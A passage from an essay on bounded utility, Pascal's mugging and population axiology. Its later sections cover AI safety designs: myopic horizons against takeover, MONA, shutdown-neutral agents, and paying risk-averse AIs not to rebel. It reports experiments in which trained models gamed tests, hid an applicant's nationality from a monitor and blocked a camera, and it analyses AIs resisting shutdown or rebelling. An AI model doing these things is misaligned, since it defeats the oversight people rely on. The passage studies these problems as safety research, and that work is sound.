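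An extra coin toss can link the lotteries. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. On tails, X and Y swap roles. Together, X and Y always create twice as many lives as W. If X takes place here and Y in a distant galaxy, replacing each with W leaves the total number of lives unchanged, although each replacement seems to be an improvement. So anyone who cares only about the total number of happy lives must sometimes take distant events into account.

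### Ignoring small probabilities

A designer could leave utility unbounded and have the system ignore any outcome less likely than some threshold, such as one in 100,000, but every outcome is that unlikely if described in enough detail. Ten more years of life could go in countless slightly different ways, and a system that ignored each of them would assign no value to living.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which uses the best and worst tails of each gamble only to break ties. This version still treats probabilities on either side of the threshold very differently. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is ranked no better than creating a single good life with a probability just above it. Just above the threshold, the system is also as willing to gamble as before. With a threshold of 0.00001, it would give up any certain good for a 0.000011 probability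 of a large enough prize.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose a system ignores probabilities below one in a million, and some activity carries a daily extinction risk of one in two million. If the system evaluates each day separately, it will always ignore the risk, even though the chance of extinction over 10,000 years is about 84%.

### Penalizing claims of enormous influence

Another option is to make the probabilities fall faster as the stakes grow. Yudkowsky discusses a leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*. If a hypothesis implies that one person's choice determines the fate of N people, the penalty divides its probability by N, on the grounds that very few people can be in that position. The expected value of a promise to save N people then stays the same however large N is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

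The penalty can make the agent impossible to convince. If N is 10¹⁰⁰, the agent needs evidence strong enough to overcome odds of 10¹⁰⁰ to 1, equivalent to seeing someone correctly predict 332 fair coin tosses in a row with no possibility of cheating. If N is 3↑↑↑3, no observation could be enough. The penalty also applies to true claims. If a few engineers really were about to make a decision on which 10¹⁶ future lives depended, a system with this penalty would start out almost certain that they weren't.

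A comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* proposes a related condition, that utility can be unbounded as long as its expected size is finite. For example, if each planet is worth one unit and the chance of exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ, the expected utility is only 2. The condition rules out St Petersburg gambles, but it requires the agent to be confident that large amounts of value are extremely unlikely.

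### Accepting recklessness

Recklessness, which some philosophers think we should accept because our intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable, has worse consequences if an infinite payoff is possible. A reckless agent prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize to any certain finite prize, so it also prefers a tiny chance of an infinite prize, which is better still. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a civilization must choose between building a utopia and searching for a way to create infinite value. Reckless members would probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as they became more certain that it couldn't succeed.

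A designer who is unsure about recklessness also cannot compromise by averaging a bounded and an unbounded utility function. Suppose an AI's utility function gives 99.9% of its weight to the bounded curve x/(x + 10) and 0.1% to x. When x is a million, the bounded part contributes about 1 and the unbounded part 1,000. Beckstead and Thomas point out that any such weighted sum is unbounded, and therefore reckless, however small the weight on the unbounded part.

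### Changing the axioms instead

Goodsell accepts unbounded utility and rejects the principle that an option is better overall if it is better whatever we learn, which is one of the principles behind the contradiction between A and B. Goodsell argues that this principle holds when there are finitely many things we could learn but not when there are infinitely many, so A and B can be equally good although A looks better for every n. Goodsell proves that the remaining principles, including the rule that any two gambles can be compared, are consistent. But an agent that follows them can know that it will prefer A after learning n, whatever n is, and still have no reason to prefer A now.

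*Utility need not be bounded* instead describes a revised version of the axioms for rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. Savage's axioms turned out to imply bounded utility. The revised axioms allow unbounded utility, give gambles like St Petersburg a secondary status, and exclude worse ones, such as a version in which every other prize is a loss. The post compares the excluded gambles to mathematical functions that have no integral. One commenter objects that people do assign some probability to these gambles and have preferences about them. A theory that excludes them gives an agent no guidance if it meets one.

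Both replies weaken the claim that logic alone requires a bound. But neither prevents the mugging, because Bostrom's mugger offers a single finite prize, and an agent maximizing an unbounded utility function would still pay him for a chance at it.

### Does physics already provide a bound?

Sandberg and Manheim argue that our decisions can produce only a finite amount of value, because the accessible universe contains a finite amount of matter and physics allows only finitely many arrangements of it. A designer might therefore hope that an explicit bound is unnecessary.

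That limit is far too high to stop the mugger. The 10¹⁸ happy days he promises amount to about 27 trillion lives of 100 years each, a tiny fraction of the 10³⁸ simulated people that Bostrom thinks one supercluster could support.

A more basic problem is that the agent can't be certain about physics. Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge a very small but non-zero chance that the laws of nature allow infinite value. An unbounded agent multiplies that chance by the value at stake, so the possibility that known physics is wrong can dominate its decisions. The mugger, for example, claims powers that known physics rules out.

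The philosopher Richard Jeffrey similarly dismissed the St Petersburg gamble because nobody could guarantee to pay the prizes. Goodsell replies that no guarantee is necessary. Suppose a player who wins the prize of 2ⁿ has only a 1/n chance of receiving it. The expected utility is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is still infinite.

Sandberg and Manheim respond first that some probabilities are too small to be meaningful. If someone assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to an event, they may never see enough evidence to believe that it has happened, and it seems absurd to give up a certain gain for something they could never believe they had received. But the smallest probability that Sandberg and Manheim consider meaningful is about 1 in e raised to the power 10¹²³, and Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is far larger than that. Their second response is that the usual case for maximizing expected value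 relies partly on repeated bets, in which luck evens out, while the question of which physical laws are true arises only once. That may be a good reason to stop maximizing expected value, but an AI system programmed to maximize it would still do so.

A designer who wants the protection of a bound has to build it into the utility function and decide where to set it. For Pascal to refuse the mugger, no outcome can be worth more than 10 quadrillion times as much to him as his wallet. If each happy day is worth as much to him as the wallet, his utility reaches that limit at about 274 billion lives of 100 years each. Further lives add nothing, including those of people who will really exist.

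## What bounded utility implies about population size

A designer who wants bounded utility has to pick a formula, and the formula determines how much each additional life counts. A simple choice is

U = 1 − exp(−N/K)

where N is the number of equally good lives and K is a scale that the designer sets. U is 0 if nobody lives, and it gets ever closer to 1 as N grows. The table sets K at 10¹¹, which is about the number of humans who have ever lived. The last column gives the largest risk of losing every life that the agent would accept for the sake of a vastly larger population.

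| Lives (N) | U | Value of adding ten billion lives | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 0.095 | 0.086 | 9 in 10 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.632 | 0.035 | 1 in 2.7 |
| 10¹² | 0.99995 | 0.0000043 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10¹³ | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ |

Ten billion extra lives add about 20,000 times less utility when there are already 10¹² lives than when there are 10¹⁰, although each life is just as good. The agent also becomes extremely cautious. If it is certain of 10¹² lives, it refuses a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing them all even if success would bring 10⁴⁰ lives, because the certain outcome has a utility of 0.99995 and the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.9999.

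But the bound doesn't make the agent cautious at every scale. With ten billion lives at stake, it would accept a 90% chance of killing everyone for a 10% chance of a huge population. If N counts only people alive now and later, humanity is roughly at that scale today.

Its caution can also do harm. With 10¹² lives at stake, the agent would let ten billion people die to lower the risk of losing everyone by about 5 in a million. An agent that simply added up lives would require a reduction of about 1 in 100 to accept the same deaths.

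### Choosing the scale and the curve

This agent would give up at most about p × K lives for a probability p of any gain, however large. At Pascal's odds of one in 10 quadrillion, that is 0.00001 of a life, so the agent would give the mugger almost nothing. A designer might raise K to 10³⁰ so that the agent still cares about the difference between large populations and enormous ones. But then the agent would give up as many as 10¹⁴ lives at the same odds, far more than the number of people alive.

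The shape of the curve matters as much as its scale. The formula N/(N + K) has the same ceiling and initial slope as the exponential curve, but it flattens much more slowly. With K at 10¹¹, ten billion extra lives are worth only about 90 times less at a population of 10¹² than at 10¹⁰. An agent with this curve would accept any risk below 9% of losing 10¹² lives in exchange for a vastly larger population, so it takes the 1-in-10,000 gamble that the exponential agent refuses.

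A practical problem is that in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 1 − exp(−N/K) rounds to exactly 1 once N passes about 3.7 trillion, so all larger populations get the same utility. Storing the distance from the ceiling instead of U only moves the problem to a larger N.

If the population is steady, the exponential curve has the same effect as a discount factor. Suppose 100 million people are born every year and the count starts now. A civilization that lasts t years then has a utility of 1 − exp(−t/1,000). An agent that discounts by 0.1% a year would give it the same score, up to a constant factor. The two rules therefore rank all gambles on how long humanity survives in the same order.

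The bounded agent's score doesn't depend on when people live, so it gives no priority to a life today over a life in the year 5000. But population growth affects how soon additional lives stop adding much to the score. If settlers in space had 10¹⁵ births a year, the first 10¹¹ births would take less than an hour, and nearly everyone born after that day would add practically nothing.

### How this differs from a variable-value view

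Extra lives also add less and less value on a variable-value view, which multiplies average wellbeing, a, by g(n), a function that levels off as the number of people, n, grows. The philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced these views in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed one in 1989 under the name Theory X′. Tarsney and Thomas describe a more general version, f(a) × g(n), which also applies a function f to average wellbeing.

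If all lives are equally good, a bounded function of the total can be the same as a variable-value view, apart from a constant. They differ when the quality of lives varies. The table uses the two populations from the earlier example of the Repugnant Conclusion.

| Rule | 10 billion at 100 | 2 trillion at 1 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² | 2 trillion at 1 |
| Bounded total, 1 − exp(−total/10¹³) | 0.095 | 0.181 | 2 trillion at 1 |
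| Variable value, a × (1 − exp(−n/10¹¹)) | 9.5 | 1.0 | 10 billion at 100 |

A bounded utility function that always rises with total welfare ranks risk-free outcomes in the same order as the total view does. A designer therefore cannot avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by bounding the total, which changes the ranking only when there is risk. A variable-value view ranks even risk-free outcomes differently from the total view.

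A variable-value view can also be unbounded. The function g has a ceiling, but average wellbeing may not, so a mugger who promises a few people unimaginably good lives could still succeed.

### Bounding each life or bounding the total

A third possibility is to cap how much any one person's life can count and then add up the results. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, distinguishes this from transforming the total. Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off by applying a curve to each person's wellbeing before adding, an effect that is lost if the curve is applied only to the total.

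| Where the curve applies | Formula | Limit if numbers grow? | Limit if lives get better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's wellbeing | Σ h(wᵢ) | No | Yes |
| The number of people | a × g(n) | Yes | No |
| The total | f(Σ wᵢ) | Yes | Yes |

Capping the value of each life would be enough in the case of the dying person to whom the devil offers ever more years, because all the years go to one person. The cap doesn't help when the offer is more people. For instance, an AI system whose objective caps each user's satisfaction score at 10 still has an unbounded objective if it can add users without limit.

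### Ancient Egypt

The exponential formula does not specify which lives N includes. If the objective is meant to measure how good the world is, N should presumably include everyone who ever lives, anywhere. But then the value of helping people today can depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt. In the 1980s, Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit discussed a similar objection to the average view, which implies that whether having a child makes the world better depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

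For the curve N/(N + K), the effect is easy to calculate. If a background population of Z lives exists whatever the agent does, the agent values x further lives in proportion to

x / (x + K + Z)

The background population adds directly to the scale, so it can easily outweigh the designer's choice of K. Counting the 10¹¹ humans who have already lived doubles a scale of 10¹¹. Counting animals raises it much more, as Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10¹⁷ beings with some level of wellbeing have already lived on Earth. They assume there were always at least 10¹¹ wild mammals and a tenth died each year, which gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

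If the count includes 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, an agent with this curve would give up 66 lives for Pascal's one-in-10-quadrillion chance of a vast payoff. Without them, it would give up only about 0.00001 of a life. How easily a mugger can exploit the system therefore depends partly on whether past mammals have moral status.

Giving small animals less weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that counting each mammal as a fiftieth of a person leaves a background population of about 10¹⁶, and that weighting by both lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex leaves about 10¹³. Life elsewhere could make the background population far larger. The universe is at least 100 times as large as the part humanity could ever reach, so if civilizations are common, we could never influence at least 99% of them.

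### Variable-value views in a large world

Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views approach a critical-level view as the background population grows. On that critical-level view, adding a life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds a level c, which equals the average wellbeing of the background population.

The proof has two main steps. A large background brings g(n) so close to its ceiling that adding people hardly changes it, which leaves only average wellbeing to matter. Then suppose an option adds n people with average wellbeing a to a background of Z beings with average wellbeing c. The overall average changes by

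n(a − c) / (n + Z)

If Z is much larger than n, the denominator is nearly the same for every option. The ranking then depends on n(a − c), which is the critical-level formula.

In the example with ten billion people at wellbeing 1, raising them all to 2 was better on the average view than creating new people at 1.5, however many were created. If there is also a background population of 10¹⁷ beings with an average wellbeing of zero, creating the new people is better on the average view when there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, as it is on the total view.

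The theorem gives no single background size that is large enough for every variable-value view, because g can level off at an arbitrarily large population. If g levels off only around 10³⁰ people, a background of 10¹⁷ leaves the view close to the total view instead.

Tarsney and Thomas work out how the background population affects the importance of preventing extinction on the average view. They assume ten billion people now at wellbeing 1, a possible future population of 10¹⁷ at wellbeing 2, a background population with average wellbeing of zero, and a 50% risk of extinction. From their results, we can calculate how much wellbeing the present generation should give up to lower that risk by one in a billion.

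| View | Background population | Share of present wellbeing worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.0000002% |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Critical-level (c = 0) | Any | 2% |

A designer might choose an averaging objective so that the system wouldn't make large sacrifices for enormous future populations. If the average includes everyone who has ever lived, the system may make those sacrifices anyway.

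The background also determines which lives are worth adding. If it consists mostly of small animals that die young, c is probably close to zero and possibly negative. Adding enough lives barely worth living can then be better than adding fewer excellent ones, which is close to the Repugnant Conclusion that these views were supposed to avoid. If the background consists mostly of flourishing alien civilizations, c could be so high that adding people with good lives makes the world worse, sometimes even worse than adding people who suffer would. Tarsney and Thomas find both results nearly as counterintuitive as the original problems.

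Other agents could also exploit this dependence. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, the inhabitants of our galaxy follow the average view and those of the Andromeda galaxy follow the total view. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of tiny creatures with wellbeing near zero and send us proof. By our own principles, we must then act like followers of the total view. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty objection, since almost any agent can be exploited in some way.

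### Counting only what comes next

The obvious fix is to leave out the past and everything else the system can't affect. But an agent that counts only people from now on can come into conflict with its own later choices, because it uses a different population for each decision.

For the average view, Tarsney and Thomas give an example that they credit to Wlodek Rabinowicz. An agent first creates either one person at wellbeing 0, who will be dead before the next choice, or one person at −1, who will live through the period after that choice. The agent then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

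- If it created the person at 0, that person no longer counts at the second choice. The agent prefers one person at 6, which gives an average of 3 from the first date.
- If it created the person at −1, that person still counts. Three people at 5 now give a better average than one at 6 (3.5 against 2.5), so the agent chooses them.

An agent that predicts its later choice therefore creates the person who suffers, because 3.5 is more than 3. Creating the person at 0 and then three people at 5 would have been better by the agent's standards at both dates.

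### A curve that ignores the background

The exponential curve avoids much of this trouble. Because exp(−(Z + x)/K) equals exp(−Z/K) × exp(−x/K), a background of Z lives multiplies every difference in utility by the same factor and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. A designer can therefore leave the ancient Egyptians and the mammals out of the calculation. Only linear and exponential curves have this property.

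It holds only if the background is unconnected to what the agent's options achieve. Beckstead and Thomas describe a case where the two are connected. To illustrate with numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy contains 10¹³ lives. One plan would create 10²⁵ lives here, but only if that galaxy is inhabited. Another would create 10¹³ lives here with a probability of one in two trillion, and only if the galaxy is empty. The first plan offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. The exponential agent with K at 10¹¹ still prefers the second, because if the galaxy is inhabited, its utility is already within 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the ceiling.

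The other drawback is that the curve has no lower bound. Total wellbeing N, measured in good lives, can be negative, and U then falls faster and faster as N decreases. At N = −10¹², U is about −22,000. This makes the agent extremely vulnerable to threats. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of suffering equal to 3.7 trillion good lives outweighs the entire difference between an empty world and the best possible one. An agent with linear utility would give up only about 0.0004 of a good life to avoid the same threat.

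### A floor under suffering

A proof by Kosonen implies that adding a floor must bring back the dependence on the background. Suppose an agent is offered a fair coin toss that raises or lowers total wellbeing by a fixed amount. If the agent likes refusing this bet at least as much as taking it, whatever the background, then each further step down must lower utility by at least as much as the step before, so utility falls without limit. By the same reasoning, utility rises without limit if the agent always likes taking the bet at least as much as refusing it. An agent with both a ceiling and a floor must therefore take the bet against some backgrounds and refuse it against others.

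A floor also makes added suffering count less and less. In another of Kosonen's examples, an agent chooses between two gambles on a coin toss. The first leads to many unhappy lives on heads and one person getting a lollipop on tails. The second leads to far more unhappy lives on heads and two lollipops on tails. Suppose the curve below zero mirrors the exponential curve above it, and a lollipop is worth a couple of seconds of happy life, or about a billionth of a lifetime. If the first gamble already risks more than about 4.6 trillion unhappy lives, the agent chooses the second, however many more unhappy lives it risks.

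### Worse for Alice and better for nobody

Kosonen's main result concerns ex ante Pareto, the principle that one option is better overall than another if it gives everyone at least as good a prospect and gives someone a better one. An agent that adds up wellbeing and applies a bounded function to the total sometimes violates this principle.

In Kosonen's example, the agent's choice affects one person, Alice, but not a large number of others. Suppose the agent's utility follows the exponential curve, and a coin toss determines whether 10¹² other people have good lives (heads) or neutral ones (tails). The agent can offer Alice a bet that gives her 20 extra good years on heads and costs her one good day on tails.

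Alice should clearly want the bet, which affects no one else. But on heads, the agent's utility is already so close to its upper bound that her 20 years add only as much utility as a third of a day would on tails. The agent therefore refuses the bet, which makes Alice's prospects worse and no one's better.

A defender could say it is reasonable to care more about gains in a bleak world than in a flourishing one. That may justify some extra weight, but the ratio here is 22,000 to 1, and Alice's own life is no bleaker on tails.

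Kosonen also proves that this holds whatever Alice's attitude to risk. If utility has both a ceiling and a floor, the coin-toss argument above shows that the agent's attitude to a bet must change with the background, while Alice's need not. The result also fits Harsanyi's theorem, because the theorem's weighted sum of utilities has no limit if everyone has equal weight and any number of people might exist.

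Ignoring tiny probabilities violates the same principle, as Kosonen also points out. If someone fires a gun into the air over a large crowd, each person enjoys the excitement and can ignore their own tiny risk of being hit, but the bullet will almost certainly hit someone.

### Is near-indifference at vast scales reasonable?

Many people would accept some of these consequences. They wouldn't risk a thriving civilization of a trillion people to get a larger one, even if the chance of losing it were only 1 in 10,000. They also don't feel that the difference between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ lives matters more than the difference between ten billion lives and none. Both judgments are consistent with a bounded utility function, but not with one that adds up lives.

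Beckstead and Thomas consider a similar defense, that it is sensible to protect a payoff that is already enormous. They reply that bounded agents also refuse good trades when the payoff is unlikely to begin with. In their example, a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers an upgrade that would save ten times as many but has a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. Each further upgrade multiplies the number saved by ten and reduces the number saved on failure by one. With the exponential curve and K at 10¹¹, the agent accepts ten upgrades and refuses the eleventh, giving up a 9.9% chance of saving another 90 trillion people to avoid a 0.1% chance of saving one person fewer.

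Beckstead argues that views on which additional lives have diminishing value face "extreme difficulties" and can't rebut the case for prioritizing the far future. The defense seems much stronger for creating people than for saving them. Someone can be nearly indifferent between a future with 10¹³ happy people and one with 10¹⁴ without thinking that the deaths of 90 trillion existing people would hardly matter. In the formula, both are the same change in N. The defense is weakest for suffering, as the lollipop example shows.

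## Short horizons and diminishing returns as safety measures

Some AI safety researchers see near-indifference at vast scales as a safeguard, although it looks like a defect in a system that makes decisions about future people. They also see advantages in systems that give no weight to anything beyond the next few steps. Power is most useful to an agent with enormous aims or plenty of time, so an agent with neither has less to gain from seizing it.

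Suppose an AI system produces one unit a year of whatever it values. It could instead spend five years taking over its owner's factories, producing nothing in the meantime, and then produce two units a year forever. With a yearly discount factor γ of 0.99, honest work is worth 100 units and the takeover 190. With γ at 0.8, honest work is worth 5 units and the takeover only 3.3. The two plans are worth the same when γ is about 0.87.

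This protection depends on how long a takeover takes. If the system needed only a week, the takeover would be worth almost twice as much as honest work even with γ at 0.8. A horizon short enough to deter a weak system may therefore be too long to deter a stronger one that could take over faster.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), by Michael Cohen and co-authors, describes an early design in which the agent's horizon ends before power gained outside could help it. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, and its objective counts only the rewards of the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so even if the agent persuaded the operator to do something for it outside, the result would come too late to earn it any reward.

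The same rule removes any reason for the agent to protect people outside the room. If the operator asks for a flood-defense plan, the agent has a reason to impress the operator before the door opens, but none to make sure the defenses still work in 50 years.

### People judge every step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the short horizon but let people supply the foresight. (The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. MONA replaces the second part:

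Score = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful a step will be later. It can depend on what the overseer predicts, but not on what actually happens afterwards. In effect γ is zero, so any long-term planning has to come from the overseer. As in Pitis's proof for γ at zero, the reward has to include the long-run value of each action, which MONA estimates using human judgment.

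The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would reject. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training on three tasks. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third used a simple agent on a grid.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests that were trivially easy to pass | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
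| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | The agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | The agent pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. A monitor that penalized any mention of nationality almost never caught this. With MONA, hiding information in the first step earned the model no extra reward, because the second step's reward didn't count towards the first.

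The ban on using real outcomes was essential. In another version of the loan task, approval depended on what a frozen copy of the model decided when given each summary, and the model again learned to hide the nationality.

### What the short horizon costs

An agent that learns only from predicted usefulness won't learn plans that are good for reasons its overseers can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer scoring each move in advance would probably have given it a low score.

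In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because the harm those systems could do was limited. They intended it for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, a model could write code that just prints the expected answers. MONA also doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the step under review.

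*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested the box-pushing task with a trained classifier giving the approval. In the original team's released data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA with perfect approval, it never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned classifier, it also never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

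That zero is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly do the task also has little ability to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might bring back the good behavior, the cheating or both.

### No preference about the date of shutdown

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a less restrictive limit. The agent can have any preferences between histories of the same length, measured by the time until someone shuts it down. It has no preference between histories of different lengths, so it chooses between them at random. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions that competent agents should meet, such an agent never gives up anything it values to change the probability of an earlier or later shutdown.

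In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow people to shut it down or spend some of its resources on resisting.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because resisting yields 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing shutdown yields only 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each possible shutdown date. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting for both dates, so the agent allows it.

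This agent can still make long-term investments. Thornley adds conditions under which it acts like someone who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die. Such a person would give up $1 today for $3 tomorrow if they would probably be alive to receive it. Designers can choose how much weight each shutdown date gets. If they weight the dates as though the chance of shutdown were always 1% per step, and the agent values only what happens before shutdown, it discounts by a factor of 0.99 per step.

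Treating the chance of shutdown as fixed makes the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn a user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 later unless someone shuts it down first. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 99%, so working has an expected value of $100 and stealing about $3. But stealing earns $1 more than working whether the agent is shut down before or after earning the $100, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft.

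Retraining can't fix a mistake that kills everyone. Suppose people will replace a system in 50 years if they are still alive, but nobody would be left to shut it down after a catastrophe. One plan raises wellbeing slightly whether or not a catastrophe occurs, but increases the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 50%. Thornley's agent must choose this plan because it is slightly better for each possible shutdown date. This is the same mistake as choosing Boom because a fixed γ already includes the risk of extinction.

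Thornley compares the agent's preferences to the philosopher Ralf Bader's population axiology, on which populations of the same size can be better or worse than each other, but populations of different sizes can't be compared. An AI that treated population size the way Thornley's agent treats shutdown dates would never sacrifice anything to make one population size more likely than another, so it would sacrifice nothing to prevent extinction. This matters because a designer might like the idea of an AI that has no preference about how many people should exist.

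### Paying a cautious AI

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes limiting how much an AI values large gains. They suggest training AIs to value the money and computing power under their own control according to an exponential curve such as

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. If the AI turns out to have goals that its developers didn't intend, people can then afford to pay it to cooperate.

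Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the AI everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Utility can't exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If people promise x dollars and the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay, it cooperates when

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds when x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. On this curve, a 51% chance of $394 is therefore better than a 50% chance of the entire universe. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount, with the same doubts about payment, would demand 98% of the universe.

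| Chance that people pay | Payment needed to prevent the rebellion |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | No amount is enough |
| 51% | $394 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 90% | $82 |

If the AI discounts later payments at 10% a year, $394 amounts to a wage of about ten cents a day. A much gentler curve, with 0.000001 in place of 0.01, would also work. The payment would then be about $3.94 million, which might still be a good price for the labor of a very capable system. A much steeper curve would cause a different problem, since the AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

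The main weakness, shown in the first row of the table, is that an AI powerful enough to be more confident of winning than of being paid will rebel, whatever the offer. An AI that is certain to receive $800 needs a 99.97% chance of success for rebellion to be worthwhile, but a cautious AI might wait until its chances are that good. Forethought accepts that the method won't restrain the most powerful systems. Thornley and MacAskill want to use the time before such systems exist to pay weaker ones to reveal their goals and help with safety research.

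### Teaching caution to language models

Nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so caution learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Kristina Zhang, Thornley and others tested this in 2026 and found that the caution partly carries over.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach caution as a character trait. They wrote descriptions with lines such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", then trained two Qwen models and two Gemma models to act as though the description were always in their instructions. The training used open-ended situations and left out the format of the main test, a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities.

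The researchers also varied the test, such as by replacing numbers with words like "likely" or having the model act through a software tool. On these versions, the best-trained Qwen models made the choice that fits the curve 90% and 95% of the time, while models trained directly on gambles did so 46% to 57% of the time. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing every gamble that was only slightly worth taking.

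The largest consistent side effect was that all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards to later ones. The evidence comes only from questionnaires, but it suggests that a designer who tries to limit how much an AI values large gains may also unintentionally shorten its horizon, which matters a great deal for future generations.

Some current models are already somewhat cautious. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four frontier models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. At the lowest stakes, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk, rising to about 15% at $10 million. Thornley and MacAskill use a far more risk-averse curve, on which a coin toss for $10 million is worth only $69.

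### Human welfare on the same curve

The curve becomes dangerous if the AI's only goal is human welfare. Suppose a dollar always buys one unit of welfare, so that caution about money becomes caution about welfare. The best possible future then has a utility just below 1, and human extinction has a utility of 0. But a future with a welfare of −2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, because the curve falls more steeply as welfare decreases.

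Such an AI would rather end humanity than accept a chance of more than one in 485 million of that bad future, even if a wonderful future was almost certain. Forethought cites such cases as a reason not to combine the curve with unconstrained welfare maximization. Thornley and MacAskill say that any concern an AI has for welfare should at least operate within rules, laws and people's instructions.

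They think developers are already heading that way. They describe the goals in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which set out how the companies want their models to behave, as roughly following instructions within constraints. The worst outcome for an AI with that goal is a serious breach of its instructions or constraints, which it can usually avoid by obeying them.

A goal of this kind doesn't specify a discount rate or a population axiology. How much weight people in 2300 get depends on who gives the instructions and who writes the constraints. If an operator asks for the cheapest way to maintain a bridge this year, the AI has no reason to consider the people who will cross it in 80 years unless a constraint requires it to.

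### Forests, dams and nuclear waste

The main objection to all these limits is that some jobs consist largely of looking after people in the distant future. A nuclear waste store has to contain its waste for thousands of years. Forests, dams and sea walls need work now that brings benefits decades later, and a constitution is supposed to bind governments that don't exist yet. If AI systems take over much of this work, a short horizon intended as a safety measure would lead them to neglect future people.

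Suppose a dam operator can save $1 million a year by skipping maintenance, but the dam then fails after 40 years and causes $1 billion of damage. An agent that counts only the current year skips the maintenance every year. Over 40 years it saves $40 million and causes 25 times as much damage.

MONA handles this well because the overseers foresee the failure and can therefore approve of maintenance. The restriction to predicted outcomes is also less of a disadvantage here than in Go. No training method can learn from the actual state of a waste store in the year 3000, so every method has to rely on someone's predictions.

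But the overseers' attitudes to time then become part of the objective. If they are biased toward the present, they may put off the maintenance every year, like the re-planner who never builds the shelter. Their predictions about the distant future will also be poor. In the box-pushing task, Farquhar and colleagues found that the less accurate the approval was, the longer the agent's horizon had to be for it to perform well. They also found that longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. A designer may therefore be most tempted to lengthen the horizon for long-term work.

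An agent trained this way also has no independent reason to correct its overseers. It will report a crack they missed only if it has learned that they approve of such reports. Overseers can encourage this habit, but only by rewarding warnings they recognize as useful.

### A curve for the AI's money alone

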